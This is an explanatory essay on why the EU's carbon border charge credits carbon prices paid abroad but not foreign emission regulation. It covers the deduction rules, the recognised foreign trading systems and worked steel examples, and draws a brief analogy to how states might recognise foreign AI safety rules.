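# Why the EU's carbon border charge credits foreign carbon prices but not foreign regulation, and what this implies for recognising foreign AI safety rules

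## The carbon border charge and the problem of crediting foreign rules

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a European Union charge on certain imported goods, proportional to the greenhouse gases released in making them. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The importer may deduct a carbon tax or similar price already paid on those emissions abroad, but not money the foreign producer spent on meeting an emission standard.

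Crediting means reducing a domestic charge or obligation because a foreign regime has already imposed a comparable one. The EU credits foreign carbon prices but not foreign climate regulation. Its reasons also matter for AI safety. States that regulate AI safety may have to decide which foreign rules to accept, and no regime in that field charges a price that could be credited.

### Carbon leakage and the EU's carbon market

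CBAM grew out of the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), in which power stations and factories must surrender one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. The EU caps the number of allowances and lowers the cap every year. Firms buy allowances at auction or from one another, and the scarcity of allowances sets the price. By 2030, installations in the system must emit 62% less than in 2005, according to *CBAM extension to downstream products*, a European Parliament briefing (Delivorias, 2026). The briefing also cites a European Commission estimate that the system had helped cut emissions from power and industry by about half by 2024. In 2025, industrial emissions fell by another 3.3% and auction revenue rose to €43.2 billion (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*).

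A carbon price that applies in only one region gives firms a reason to produce elsewhere. A conventional blast furnace emits roughly two tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. With allowances at about €75, a European mill that had to buy allowances for all its emissions would pay about €150 per tonne of steel, while a rival in a country without a carbon price would pay nothing. The result is carbon leakage. According to the European Commission, companies may move carbon-intensive production to countries with weaker climate policy, or cheaper and dirtier imports may displace EU products. Either way, emissions shift abroad instead of falling, and the world total rises if the foreign plant is less efficient.

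It is harder to say how much leakage has happened. Delivorias cites a 2023 analysis in which European Central Bank analysts credited the EU ETS with cutting emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, but also found substantial evidence that companies were shifting carbon-intensive activities out of the EU. The pressure to move should grow as the cap falls, since scarcer allowances cost more.

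The EU's older remedy was free allocation, which gave industries exposed to foreign competition most of their allowances at no charge. A plant with free allowances still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell the ones it does not use. But little of the carbon cost reaches the price of steel, so buyers have little reason to use less steel or switch to a cleaner material. Governments also forgo the revenue from auctioning the allowances. And because the free allowances have to fit under a shrinking cap, the EU cannot keep giving out as many indefinitely.

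CBAM puts the carbon cost on imports instead of sparing domestic producers from it, and European Sources Online describes it as the replacement for the earlier protections against leakage. The EU has to phase in the charge as it phases out free allowances. If it charged imports in full while its own producers kept their free allowances, foreign producers would bear a cost that their European rivals escaped. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, free allocation for CBAM goods therefore falls by only 2.5% in 2026, by about half by 2030 and to zero in 2034, and the charge on imports rises as it falls.

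The amounts are small so far. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), written for Sandbag, which campaigns for stronger carbon pricing, estimates that the free allocation withdrawn from iron and steel plants in 2026 is worth about €230 million, or roughly three million allowances. Even this pace of withdrawal is disputed. Neder reports that the Commission's July 2026 review of the carbon market and a draft by Peter Liese, the MEP in charge of the file, would both increase free allocation. Liese argues that industry needs the money to decarbonise. Neder replies that CBAM already lets European mills raise their prices, and she points to increases in January 2026 of €13 per tonne for flat steel and €9 for long steel, well above the mills' added carbon costs. However, one month of prices is weak evidence for that claim. The outcome still matters to foreign governments, because more free allocation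 in Europe means a smaller border charge, and so less from which to deduct a foreign carbon price.

### What the charge covers, and from when

Importers of CBAM goods must count the goods' embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in producing them, and surrender one CBAM certificate for each tonne. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the certificate price is the weighted average of EU ETS auction prices, set quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027. The price for the first quarter of 2026 was €75.36. *CBAM Certificates*, from Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA, lists €75.28 for the second quarter.

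*Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) exempts from the charge anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes a year of iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers and cement combined. This frees the vast majority of importers from the scheme but keeps at least 99% of the embedded emissions in it. Electricity and hydrogen have no such threshold. Goods from a few neighbouring countries, including Norway and Switzerland, are fully exempt. Even this exemption, the EU's most generous form of recognition, depends on a carbon price. Under the legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the country must take part in the EU ETS or have fully linked its own trading system to it, and the carbon price must effectively be charged on the emissions in the goods.

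The EU has introduced the scheme in stages. *Regulation 2023/956* (EU Monitor, 2023) gives the dates of the founding law, and *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) gives the dates for the first payments.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | The Parliament and the Council sign the CBAM regulation, which enters into force on 17 May |
| 1 October 2023 | Importers begin to report embedded emissions, without paying |
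| 1 January 2026 | Goods imported from this date incur the charge |
| 1 February 2027 | Sales of certificates begin, for goods imported in 2026 |
| 30 September 2027 | Deadline for the first annual declaration and surrender of certificates |
| 1 January 2028 | Planned start of the wider scope |

Because of the gap between the third and fourth rows, importers have been building up a liability through 2026 without yet buying any certificates.

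The last row comes from a provisional deal that the Council of the EU announced in *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) on 1 December. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament agreed to add 417 "downstream" products (goods made largely of steel or aluminium). The Commission had proposed 180 in December 2025. Under the original scope, a European maker of industrial radiators pays more for its steel because of the carbon price, while a foreign maker can use untaxed steel and ship the finished radiator to Europe without paying any charge. Leakage then moves one step along the supply chain. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost, if imports hold at least 10% of the EU market for it, and if its production emits at least 150,000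 tonnes of CO2. The annual value of imports inside the scheme would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

The deal also gives the Commission stronger tools against evasion and, as Reuters reported in *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), a way to exempt goods temporarily in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". The Parliament had voted in September against an emergency brake for price spikes, but the deal restores it with conditions. According to Nick Ogilvie of the consultancy CarbonChain, cited in Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026), import prices must be 62% above their five-year average for six months before the brake can apply, and it can apply for at most one year in ten. Makers of cars and farm machinery had asked for a slower start because, they said, suppliers of complex products cannot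 yet provide reliable emissions data.

Both institutions still have to adopt the package formally, and the full text had not appeared by 2 December. The terms reported so far concern scope, evasion, electricity and exemptions. None would credit foreign regulation.

### Which foreign climate policies earn a deduction

Governments can make emitting costly in several ways, which CBAM treats differently. China, the world's largest steel producer, uses all of them.

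An explicit carbon price is either a tax on greenhouse gas emissions themselves or the market price of allowances to emit them. China extended its national emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, so a steelmaker there must now hold allowances for its emissions, much as a European one must.

An indirect carbon price comes from a tax or subsidy that changes the cost of emitting but is not set per tonne of emissions. China's tax on petrol and diesel, for example, makes a steelworks' lorries more expensive to run. One could convert the tax into an amount per tonne of CO2, but the government charges it by the litre of fuel.

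A non-price measure requires or forbids something without charging for each tonne of emissions. In China, for example, mandatory standards limit the energy a mill may use per tonne of output in its main processes. A mill over the limit has to invest in better equipment or change how it runs, which may cost a great deal, but it is not charged for its emissions.

CBAM gives importers a deduction only for explicit carbon prices. The European Parliament and Council of the EU allow importers to surrender fewer certificates in line with "the carbon price effectively paid" abroad. *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM*, from the commodity news service Fastmarkets, describes a May 2026 draft of the detailed rules that limits the deduction to binding taxes, levies and fees on carbon and to trading systems that place real obligations on the plants they cover. Importers get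 no deduction for fuel excise or emission standards, however much these cost the producer.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two foreign mills each emit two tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the certificate price is €75 per tonne of CO2, and free allocation has ended. One mill pays a carbon tax of €15 per tonne of CO2, or €30 per tonne of steel. Its importer owes €150 minus that €30, or €120. The other mill spends €30 per tonne of steel on complying with a technical standard, and its importer owes the full €150. Climate policy at home and at the border therefore adds €150 to the cost of a tonne of the taxed mill's steel and €180 to the regulated mill's, even though the two governments imposed equal costs. If the standard lowers the regulated mill's measured emissions, its importer needs fewer certificates but still can't deduct the cost of compliance.

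The EU's charge gives no credit for much of the world's climate policy. The European Commission counts some 80 carbon pricing instruments in 95 jurisdictions, which together covered about 28% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. The remaining 72% faced no explicit price, so any climate policy that applies to them must work through indirect prices, regulation or subsidies. These are shares of all emissions, and the share among goods that the EU imports may be quite different. A government that chose standards over a tax can fairly object that its producers have to pay as if it had done nothing.

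### The same decision for AI safety rules

An AI safety regime is the set of binding rules by which a state requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess, limit and report severe risks. Typically, a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, put in place safeguards that match the test results, protect the model against theft, and tell the authorities about serious incidents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places roughly these duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Compliance takes staff and computing time, and sometimes causes months of delay. However, developers do not pay a set price per unit of risk, as emitters do per tonne of carbon when they buy certificates at auction, so in climate policy terms all of these duties are non-price measures.

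A state that imposes such duties may worry about something like leakage, in which developers move to a laxer jurisdiction or customers switch to models built in one. If it responds by restricting market access for models from places with weaker rules, it must decide which foreign regimes are good enough to count. Few writers on either subject have drawn this comparison with carbon, and it has a limit, since CBAM puts a charge on goods while an AI regulator would more likely admit a model or keep it out. Applied literally to AI, the EU's rule would give foreign safety regimes no credit, because none of them includes a price to deduct. Whether that result would be sensible depends on why the EU credits only prices, and on whether those reasons hold when no regime sets a price.

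## What the deduction counts and how it is calculated

In Regulation 2023/956, the founding CBAM law, Article 3(29) defines a carbon price and Article 9 sets out when an importer may deduct one. The definition covers only money that a producer pays on its emissions, so foreign regulation does not count, although neither article excludes it by name.

Under Article 3(29), a carbon price is a monetary amount paid in a country outside the EU under a scheme to reduce carbon emissions. It must be a tax, levy or fee, or take the form of allowances in an emissions trading system, and the scheme must calculate it on the greenhouse gases released in producing the goods. Suppose a government's climate policy bans an old type of furnace and a mill spends €50 million on a new one. The mill has paid no carbon price under this definition, because the money went to an equipment maker and nobody calculated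 the amount on the mill's emissions.

Article 9 allows an importer to surrender fewer certificates to reflect a carbon price on the declared embedded emissions, but only if the producer has effectively paid it. The importer must take into account any rebate or other compensation available in the country concerned, and must keep proof of payment. Someone independent of both the importer and the foreign authorities must certify the documents, so a letter from a ministry confirming that a steelworks paid its carbon tax is not enough.

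In 2025, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended Article 9 so that importers can claim a deduction for a carbon price paid in any third country, rather than only in the country of origin. If a Korean mill casts a steel slab and a Vietnamese mill rolls it into sheet, the importer of the sheet can now claim the price that the Korean mill paid. The amendment also lets the Commission publish default carbon prices, which can be used instead of a plant's own payment records.

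### The May draft and the November regulation

Article 9 left the calculation rules to the Commission, which set them only towards the end of the first charging year. The Commission published Implementing Regulation 2026/2498 on 16 November 2026, according to *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin.

The Commission had published a draft in May for four weeks of comment. Fastmarkets reported that it set general criteria without naming individual foreign systems. The draft rules were to apply retrospectively to imports from 1 January 2026. The final regulation names individual systems. According to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026), the recognised systems include those of Türkiye, China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries.

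Listing eligible systems by name makes a claim easier to prove. If the rules set only criteria, each importer would have to show that a foreign scheme met them. The Commission has already decided that the listed systems qualify, so the importer only has to show how much the producer paid.

The draft also covered carbon credits, certificates that each represent a tonne of emissions cut or avoided. Some carbon pricing systems let a firm hand in credits instead of allowances or tax. The credits may be domestic or come from abroad under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. According to Fastmarkets, the draft accepted systems that allow domestic credits, and the use of international Article 6 credits up to 10%.

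Some limit on international credits is easy to justify, because they often cost much less than allowances. A steelworks that covered all its emissions with cheap foreign credits would hardly face a carbon price at home. The 10% figure comes from the draft, so importers would need to check it against the adopted text before relying on it.

### Which payments qualify

Most of the tests in the final regulation, as Haas describes them, spell out the wording of the two articles. The payment has to be a carbon tax, levy or fee, or a payment under a mandatory emissions trading or baseline-and-credit system. (In a baseline-and-credit system, the government sets an emissions limit per tonne of product, and plants above the limit buy credits from plants below it.)

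The scheme has to impose binding obligations on producers. An importer therefore can't deduct what a producer spends voluntarily, whether on offsets or on investments it chose using an internal carbon price.

The scheme also has to cover goods sold at home, not only exports. Otherwise, a government could charge a carbon price only on steel bound for Europe. The importer would deduct that price from the CBAM bill, so the total cost of exporting would stay the same and the revenue would go to the foreign treasury instead of Europe. Producers would still pay nothing for emissions from the steel they sold at home.

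The foreign government must have charged for the same emissions that the EU is about to charge for. Showing this takes a good deal of bookkeeping, because governments usually price the emissions of a whole plant, while CBAM requires a figure for one product. According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the EU's measurement rules require foreign producers to calculate a plant's emissions and then attribute them to its production processes. The carbon payment must be attributed to the product in the same way, including any payment on precursors, which are input materials (such as pig iron) whose emissions count towards the finished good.

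An importer can deduct a foreign carbon price only if it was paid on emissions that CBAM charges for. For aluminium, CBAM counts the smelter's direct emissions but not those from generating its electricity. A smelter may pay more for power because the power station has to buy allowances, and the extra cost can be large because smelting uses so much electricity. The importer cannot deduct that cost, because CBAM does not charge for the power station's emissions.

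The producer must also have actually paid the carbon price. The EU does not count a free allowance as a cost when the mill uses it up, although an economist would, since the mill could have sold it. Operators have to support their claims with payment records and allowance transactions, and there is no payment to record for a free allowance.

Operators then subtract free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates, refunds and other compensation to get the effective carbon price. Article 9 refers to compensation "available" in the country, which suggests that a rebate counts even if the producer never claimed it. "Other compensation" can be hard to identify. If a government taxes its steelworks €20 million and refunds €15 million through a dedicated scheme, the effective payment is €5 million. If it instead gives them €15 million in cheaper electricity or grants for new equipment, someone has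 to judge whether the support compensates for the tax or would have existed anyway.

The EU is more lenient with countries it exempts from CBAM, such as Norway. Under the text on EUR-Lex, their producers may receive rebates that do not exceed those under the EU ETS. For producers in other countries, the EU subtracts any foreign rebate in full from the carbon price it credits, and adjusts separately for its own rebates.

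The last test is certification. The operator of the foreign plant fills in the Commission's electronic template, and an accredited certifier checks the report to the standard of "reasonable assurance", the auditors' term for a positive opinion that the figures contain no material error. The certifier must assess whether the plant paid and whether it calculated the amount correctly.

An importer who declares a plant's actual emissions can avoid this step by using the Commission's default carbon price. The default price is mandatory for importers who declare default emissions, the standard values for goods without plant data. This restriction makes sense because a default emissions value doesn't describe any particular plant, so one plant's payments can't sensibly be set against it.

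Importers with actual data can choose between certified payments and the default, which gives the Commission a reason to set defaults low. If it set a default at the average that a country's producers pay, importers would claim the certified payments of plants that had paid more and use the default for plants that had paid less. Together, they would deduct more than the producers had paid. Even a low default may be attractive for small sums, because certification costs money.

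### Fuel taxes and tradable limits

A carbon tax on fuel qualifies for the deduction, but an ordinary excise duty on fuel does not, even when it costs the buyer the same. Many governments collect their carbon tax on fuel because fuel is easier to measure than emissions. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of CO2, so a carbon tax of €15 per tonne adds about four cents to the price of a litre, as would an excise duty of four cents.

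A government sets the rate of a carbon tax by each fuel's carbon content, so coal is taxed more than gas for the same heat, and the total corresponds to an amount per tonne of CO2. The tax therefore meets the requirement in Article 3(29) that the scheme calculate the payment on greenhouse gases. An ordinary excise does not, because its rate is set by the litre.

The test therefore depends partly on the form of the charge. If a government replaced its excise with a carbon tax that raised the same revenue, with rates based on carbon content, its exporters would get a deduction even if some of them paid no more than before.

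Baseline-and-credit systems are even closer to regulation. If the baseline is 1.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, a mill that emits 2.0 tonnes must buy credits for the extra 0.1, while a mill that emits 1.8 tonnes earns credits it can sell. At a credit price of €10, the mill above the baseline pays €1 per tonne of steel, which the importer can deduct. Averaged over all the mill's emissions, that is €0.50 per tonne of CO2.

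If the government keeps the limit but abolishes trading, every mill has to meet 1.9 tonnes by itself. The mill at 2.0 tonnes might do so by spending €1 per tonne of steel on better equipment. Its cost is the same as before, but the importer can't deduct the €1 because the limit is now an ordinary emission standard.

The EU's decision not to credit regulation is largely consistent with how it treats carbon prices. It deducts what a producer pays on the tonnes it still emits, but not what the producer spends to avoid emitting. A mill that installs better equipment to avoid a carbon tax therefore gets no deduction for the equipment. A carbon price usually imposes both costs. A standard imposes only the cost of avoiding emissions, because a producer that complies with it pays nothing on the emissions that remain.

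### One consignment of steel

The calculation takes two steps:

effective carbon price = (carbon payments − compensation) ÷ emissions

certificates deducted = embedded emissions × effective carbon price ÷ certificate price

For example, a mill makes 1,000 tonnes of steel, emitting 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, in a country where allowances cost €10 per tonne of CO2. The government gives the mill 90% of its allowances free and the mill buys the rest, so it pays an average of €1 per tonne of CO2. On 2,000 tonnes of embedded emissions, that comes to €2,000, or about 26.5 certificates at the price of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026.

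If the importer owed a certificate for every tonne, the deduction would reduce the number of certificates from 2,000 to about 1,973.5 and the bill from €150,720 to €148,720, a saving of 1.3%. Without free allocation in the exporting country, the mill would have paid the full €10 per tonne, and the importer could have deducted €20,000, or about 265 certificates.

The figure for 2026 will differ a little, because the conversion uses the average certificate price for the year and, for payments in other currencies, the Commission's annual exchange rates. If the EU price rises to an average of €80, the same €2,000 is worth 25 certificates. The importer loses almost nothing, since each certificate then costs more.

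The €1 in this example is the mill's average cost per tonne of emissions, but its incentive to cut emissions is larger. It saves the full €10 for each tonne it cuts, as long as it keeps its free allowances. So if the EU wanted to credit the pressure that a foreign carbon price puts on producers, it would credit €10 per tonne rather than €1.

Average cost is the natural measure if the aim is to prevent leakage, since a lower total carbon bill lets a foreign mill undercut a European one. But it makes the deduction a poor measure of the strength of foreign climate policy, even when that policy is a carbon price. A government could double its allowance price from €10 to €20 and raise free allocation from 90% to 95%. Its mills would have twice the incentive to cut emissions, but the deduction would still be €1 per tonne.

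### The adjustment for the EU's free allowances

The example so far leaves out the largest item in an early CBAM bill, the adjustment for free allowances. European mills still receive most of their allowances free, so the EU subtracts an amount for this from every importer's obligation, whether or not the exporting country has a carbon price. Implementing Regulation 2025/2620 sets out how to calculate the adjustment. The importer must declare the number of certificates left after both this adjustment and the deduction for a foreign carbon price, according to *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*, a guide to the amended rules by the law firm HSF Kramer.

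The adjustment starts from a benchmark, the emissions per tonne of product that the EU uses to calculate a plant's free allowances. It reduces the number of certificates due by roughly the tonnage times the benchmark times the share of free allocation still in place.

Suppose the benchmark in the example is 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel (a round number for illustration). In 2026, with 97.5% of free allocation still in place, the adjustment removes 1,365 of the 2,000 certificates, about fifty times as many as the foreign carbon price removes. The table holds the benchmark, emissions and all prices constant and follows the 2023 phase-out schedule, which the EU may still slow down.

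| Year | Free allocation still in place | Certificates after the EU adjustment | After deducting the foreign price | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 635 | 608.5 | about €45,900 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 1,279 | 1,252.5 | about €94,400 |
| 2034 | 0% | 2,000 | 1,973.5 | about €148,700 |

The deduction is worth €2,000 in every row, but it covers about 4% of the bill in 2026 and just over 1% in 2034. This assumes that the importer can deduct the foreign price on all 2,000 tonnes, including those that the EU adjustment has already removed. Article 9 suggests this is allowed, because it refers to the declared embedded emissions.

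On the same assumption, a fairly low foreign carbon price could cancel the importer's bill in the early years. If a mill paid about €24 on every tonne of CO2, its importer would owe nothing in 2026, but by 2034 the mill would have to pay the full €75 to have the same effect. If the mill paid more than was needed to cancel the bill, the importer would not get a refund, because Article 9 provides only for a reduction in the number of certificates.

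The EU therefore counts net payments for both European and foreign producers. It reduces the charge to account for the allowances European producers get for free, and reduces the deduction when foreign producers get free allowances too. A foreign government can object to the level of the benchmark or the pace of the phase-out, but it can't easily claim that the EU ignores free allocation at home while penalising it abroad.

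### The systems on the list

Being on the list may reduce the charge only slightly, as China's carbon market shows. According to the headline of the Caixin report, the EU has recognised the market but will not count free allowances towards the deduction, only what companies spend on buying allowances. China hands out most allowances free, in proportion to output. If a steelworks received 97% of the allowances it needed free and bought the rest at €10 each, its effective carbon price would be €0.30 per tonne of CO2, or 0.4% of the price of a CBAM certificate.

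Türkiye is in a similar position. Taşkın (2026), in *Türkiye'nin emisyon ticaret sistemi AB'nin karbon tüzüğünde yer aldı*, reports that the Commission named the country's emissions trading system in the annex to the regulation. Governments often start a trading system by giving away nearly all the allowances so that firms can get used to it. If a Turkish mill received its allowances free, its importer would have no carbon price to deduct, even though the mill belonged to a recognised system.

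The Indian case raised a more basic doubt about whether the country's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme involves a carbon price at all. Under the scheme, the government sets targets for emissions per unit of output. It had set them for 490 industrial units by October 2026, according to IANS's *India, EU agree to continue talks on CBAM issue* (2026). Plants that beat their target earn credits, and plants that miss it have to buy them. Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, argued in July that the scheme may not meet the conditions of Article 9. They point out that a credit certifies a tonne of emissions that someone has reduced, avoided or offset. On that view, a credit rewards a plant for cutting emissions, unlike an allowance, which a plant must hold in order to emit.

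That describes a plant that beats its target well enough. But a plant that misses its target has to pay in proportion to its excess emissions under a binding scheme, which looks much more like a carbon price. Britain recognised India's scheme under its own border charge in September, as Business Standard's *India's carbon credit scheme gets UK nod* (2026) reported. Indian and EU officials met on 12 October but agreed only to continue technical talks about recognition. Five weeks later, India's system was among those that Haas names as recognised.

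This settles the scheme's eligibility in practice, though perhaps not beyond legal challenge. Article 3(29) mentions allowances under an emissions trading system but not credits, and the Commission can't widen the founding law through an implementing regulation. It must therefore regard buying compulsory credits as a form of payment the law already covers. That reading is reasonable, since a plant above its target has to pay whether it buys allowances or credits.

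An Indian mill that meets its target exactly pays nothing, so its importer deducts nothing, however much the mill spent to meet the target. Most of the deductions will come from mills that missed their targets, which foreign exporters may find perverse. A carbon tax also produces a larger deduction for the dirtier of two mills, because that mill pays more tax. But the dirtier mill's emissions also incur a higher border charge, and at current prices the extra charge is far larger than the extra deduction.

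Canada's output-based pricing has the same structure but a much higher price. Under the federal version, an industrial plant has an emissions limit that depends on how much it produces. It must pay the government a charge or surrender credits for each tonne above the limit, and it earns credits for each tonne below. A binding charge on measured emissions above a baseline meets the eligibility criteria, whether it is called a fee or a baseline-and-credit system.

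The deduction would still be modest. Suppose a Canadian mill emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, has a limit of 1.8, and faces a charge equivalent to €70 per tonne of CO2 above the limit. It pays €14 per tonne of steel, or €7 per tonne of CO2 when averaged over all its emissions. The mill would save €70 by cutting one more tonne of CO2, so it has almost the same incentive to cut emissions as a European competitor, but its importer can deduct only €7 per tonne of embedded emissions.

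## How foreign regulation lowers the charge through measured emissions

The EU gives no deduction for a foreign emission standard, but a standard can still lower the charge, because it usually reduces the emissions the importer pays for. If a government bans an old type of furnace and a steelworks installs a cleaner one, importers need fewer certificates for its steel. They don't have to show that the ban exists or what it cost.

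The charge applies to the carbon content of the goods, which already reflects the effect of past policies on the plant's emissions. In *Collaborating and Delivering on Climate Action through a Climate Club*, which Germany commissioned for its G7 presidency, Stern and Lankes (2022) call this an outcome-based approach. They contrast it with estimating a carbon-price equivalent for each foreign policy.

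Boute (2024) argues in *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries* that CBAM implicitly recognises emission standards, efficiency requirements and technology bans, because importers can declare the lower emissions that result. He is replying to legal scholars, who have mostly criticised CBAM for ignoring regulation. He adds that such rules act more directly on emissions than a carbon price does. A ban forces a mill to replace a dirty furnace that it could keep running under a carbon price as long as it paid. A strict rule may therefore lower the border charge more than a modest carbon tax would.

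The argument also applies to the complaint that regulated producers pay as if their governments had done nothing. In the earlier example, a mill spent €30 per tonne of steel to meet a standard, and its importer still owed €150 for two tonnes of CO2. If the mill would have emitted 2.4 tonnes without the standard, its importer would have owed €180, so the standard saved €30 at the border, as much as it cost the mill. The complaint is fair only if the mill would have emitted less than 2.4 tonnes without the standard.

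The method takes no account of why a plant's emissions are low. A mill benefits equally from a strict standard, a government grant for new equipment or a plentiful supply of scrap. The EU therefore doesn't have to decide which foreign laws count as climate policy, but a country with no climate policy may also get a low charge.

### Actual and default values

A standard lowers the charge only if the importer declares the plant's actual emissions. An accredited verifier must check the operator's figures and write a report, which according to Boute must cover the plant's direct emissions and those of its input materials. The importer uses the verified figure in the annual declaration, and the national authority can demand more certificates if that figure is too low.

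The verifier needs to understand furnaces, fuel records and production data, but not the exporting country's climate law. In this respect, verifying emissions is simpler than certifying a carbon price, which requires accounting for rebates and other compensation.

Importers without verified emissions figures use the Commission's default values. These have to be fairly high, because importers would otherwise use the default for dirty plants and declare actual emissions for clean ones. Default carbon prices have to be low for the same reason. Under the original rules, as Boute described them in 2024, the Commission used the average of the worst-performing 10% of European plants when it had no reliable data for the exporting country.

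The Commission also adds a mark-up to default values. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which started the negotiations that led to the December 2026 deal, would waive the mark-up for some downstream goods made from many materials. Manufacturers of such goods would struggle to collect verified figures from every supplier, so a penalty for using defaults would make little sense. The same proposal would require a plant to register with the EU before importers could use its actual emissions. The operator could give importers a summary and withhold commercially sensitive data.

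### What a standard costs and what it saves

The following example uses a certificate price of €75. It leaves out the EU's adjustment for free allowances, which would lower the bills of foreign and European mills by about the same amount.

At €75 per tonne of CO2, an importer pays €150 for a tonne of steel from an unregulated foreign mill that emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 to make it. In another country, the law requires a similar mill to cut its emissions to 1.4 tonnes. The cut costs that mill €60 per tonne of CO2 avoided, or €36 per tonne of steel, and its importer pays €105 at the border, for a total of €141. A European mill that made the same cut would also spend €36 and pay €105 for allowances. It would choose to make the cut because avoiding a tonne of CO2 costs €60, while emitting it costs €75.

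The result changes if the cut costs €120 per tonne avoided. The foreign mill still has to make the cut, so it spends €72 and its importer pays €105, for a total of €177. A European mill would skip the cut and pay €150.

| Mill | Emissions per tonne of steel | Cost of the cut | Carbon charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, unregulated | 2.0 t | €0 | €150 | €150 |
| Foreign, must cut at €60 per tonne | 1.4 t | €36 | €105 | €141 |
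| European, can cut at €60 per tonne | 1.4 t | €36 | €105 | €141 |
| Foreign, must cut at €120 per tonne | 1.4 t | €72 | €105 | €177 |
| European, can cut at €120 per tonne | 2.0 t | €0 | €150 | €150 |

The regulated mill in the fourth row is €27 worse off than its European rival because avoiding 0.6 tonnes of emissions cost it €45 per tonne more than the EU price. Where the rule costs less than the EU price, the regulated mill is no worse off than a European one.

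This has to hold for each tonne avoided, not only on average. Suppose the €36 consists of 0.4 tonnes avoided at €30 each and 0.2 tonnes at €120 each. The average is still €60, but a European mill would make only the €30 cuts, spending €12 on them and €120 on allowances for the remaining 1.6 tonnes. Its total would be €132, €9 less than the regulated mill's.

If the EU deducted compliance costs as well, it would favour imports. The importer of steel from the mill that cut at €60 would owe €69 instead of €105, and the combined cost of the cut and the charge would fall to €105. A European mill that made the same cut at the same cost would still bear €141. The combined cost for the mill that cut at €120 would also be €105, because the larger deduction would cancel the larger expense. Foreign governments and producers would then have little reason to keep the cost of a rule down, since the EU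 would in effect cover it on every tonne exported to Europe.

A narrower deduction, limited to costs above €75 per tonne avoided, would not have this effect. It would take €27 off the bill in the fourth row and leave the total at €150, the same as for the European mill. But to apply it, the EU would need to know what each tonne of reduction had cost and what the mill would have emitted without the rule, and emissions reports include neither figure.

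### The objection about costs above the EU price

Boute reports an objection from the trade law scholars Espa and Holzer, and from Marín Durán. They accept that a regulated producer's bill falls when its emissions fall, but point out that the reduction does not reflect the full cost of complying. In the example, they would be right about the €27. Boute says that regulation often costs more per tonne than the price in emissions trading systems, so the problem is probably not rare.

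Espa and Holzer also argue that producers under traditional regulation may bear a carbon cost twice, once implicitly at home and again in the EU. The example only partly supports this. The regulated mill spends money to avoid 0.6 tonnes and its importer pays for the other 1.4 tonnes, so nobody pays twice for the same tonne. European mills also bear both kinds of cost. The EU ETS doesn't refund what they spend on cleaner equipment, even if national law required the equipment.

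Still, the mill under the expensive rule emits 30% less than the European mill and bears a higher total cost. Its government may have had good reason to impose the rule early, since a technology that now costs €120 per tonne of emissions avoided may become much cheaper once several steelworks have built it.

The strength of the objection depends on what CBAM is supposed to equalise. *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026) quotes Mohammed Chahim, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the December deal, on making exporters "pay the same carbon price as European producers". By that standard the EU treats the regulated mill correctly, because its importer pays €75 for each tonne emitted, just as a European mill does. This also fits the aim of preventing leakage, since a mill with costs of €177 is unlikely to take business from one with costs of €150.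 If the aim were to share the total burden of climate policy equally, the EU would have to count the extra €27.

Boute concedes that measured emissions don't fully reflect the cost of regulation. His main defence of the EU's choice is that there is no established method for converting that cost into a carbon price. Whether leaving part of the cost uncounted amounts to discrimination is a separate question of trade law.

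### Rules that don't show up in the measurements

The example assumes that the importer declares actual emissions. Suppose the default value is 2.2 tonnes and the importer of steel from the mill that cut emissions at €60 a tonne has no verified figure. The bill then rises from €105 to €165, and the total, including the cost of the cuts, is €201. The mill has met a strict standard but is worse off than an unregulated mill whose 2.0 tonnes were verified.

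Verifying emissions would save €60 per tonne of steel, which makes it worthwhile for a large exporter. An exporter selling 100 tonnes a year would save only €6,000, which may not cover the cost of verification. Verifiers may also be scarce. Boute cites a 2023 warning from the Conference Board, a business research group, that a lack of expertise could create bottlenecks for importers. If a country has many small producers, most of its exports could therefore be charged at default values, at least at first, even if every producer meets a strict standard.

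Electricity is a bigger gap, because the charge on aluminium and steel leaves out power-station emissions, though the charge on cement and fertilisers includes them. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the power comes from coal, generating it releases about 14 tonnes of CO2, several times what the smelter emits. A government that closed its coal plants could eliminate most of the emissions from making aluminium without changing the importer's bill. Importers of coal-powered aluminium aren't charged for those 14 tonnes, so the charge gives no advantage to a country that cleans up its grid.

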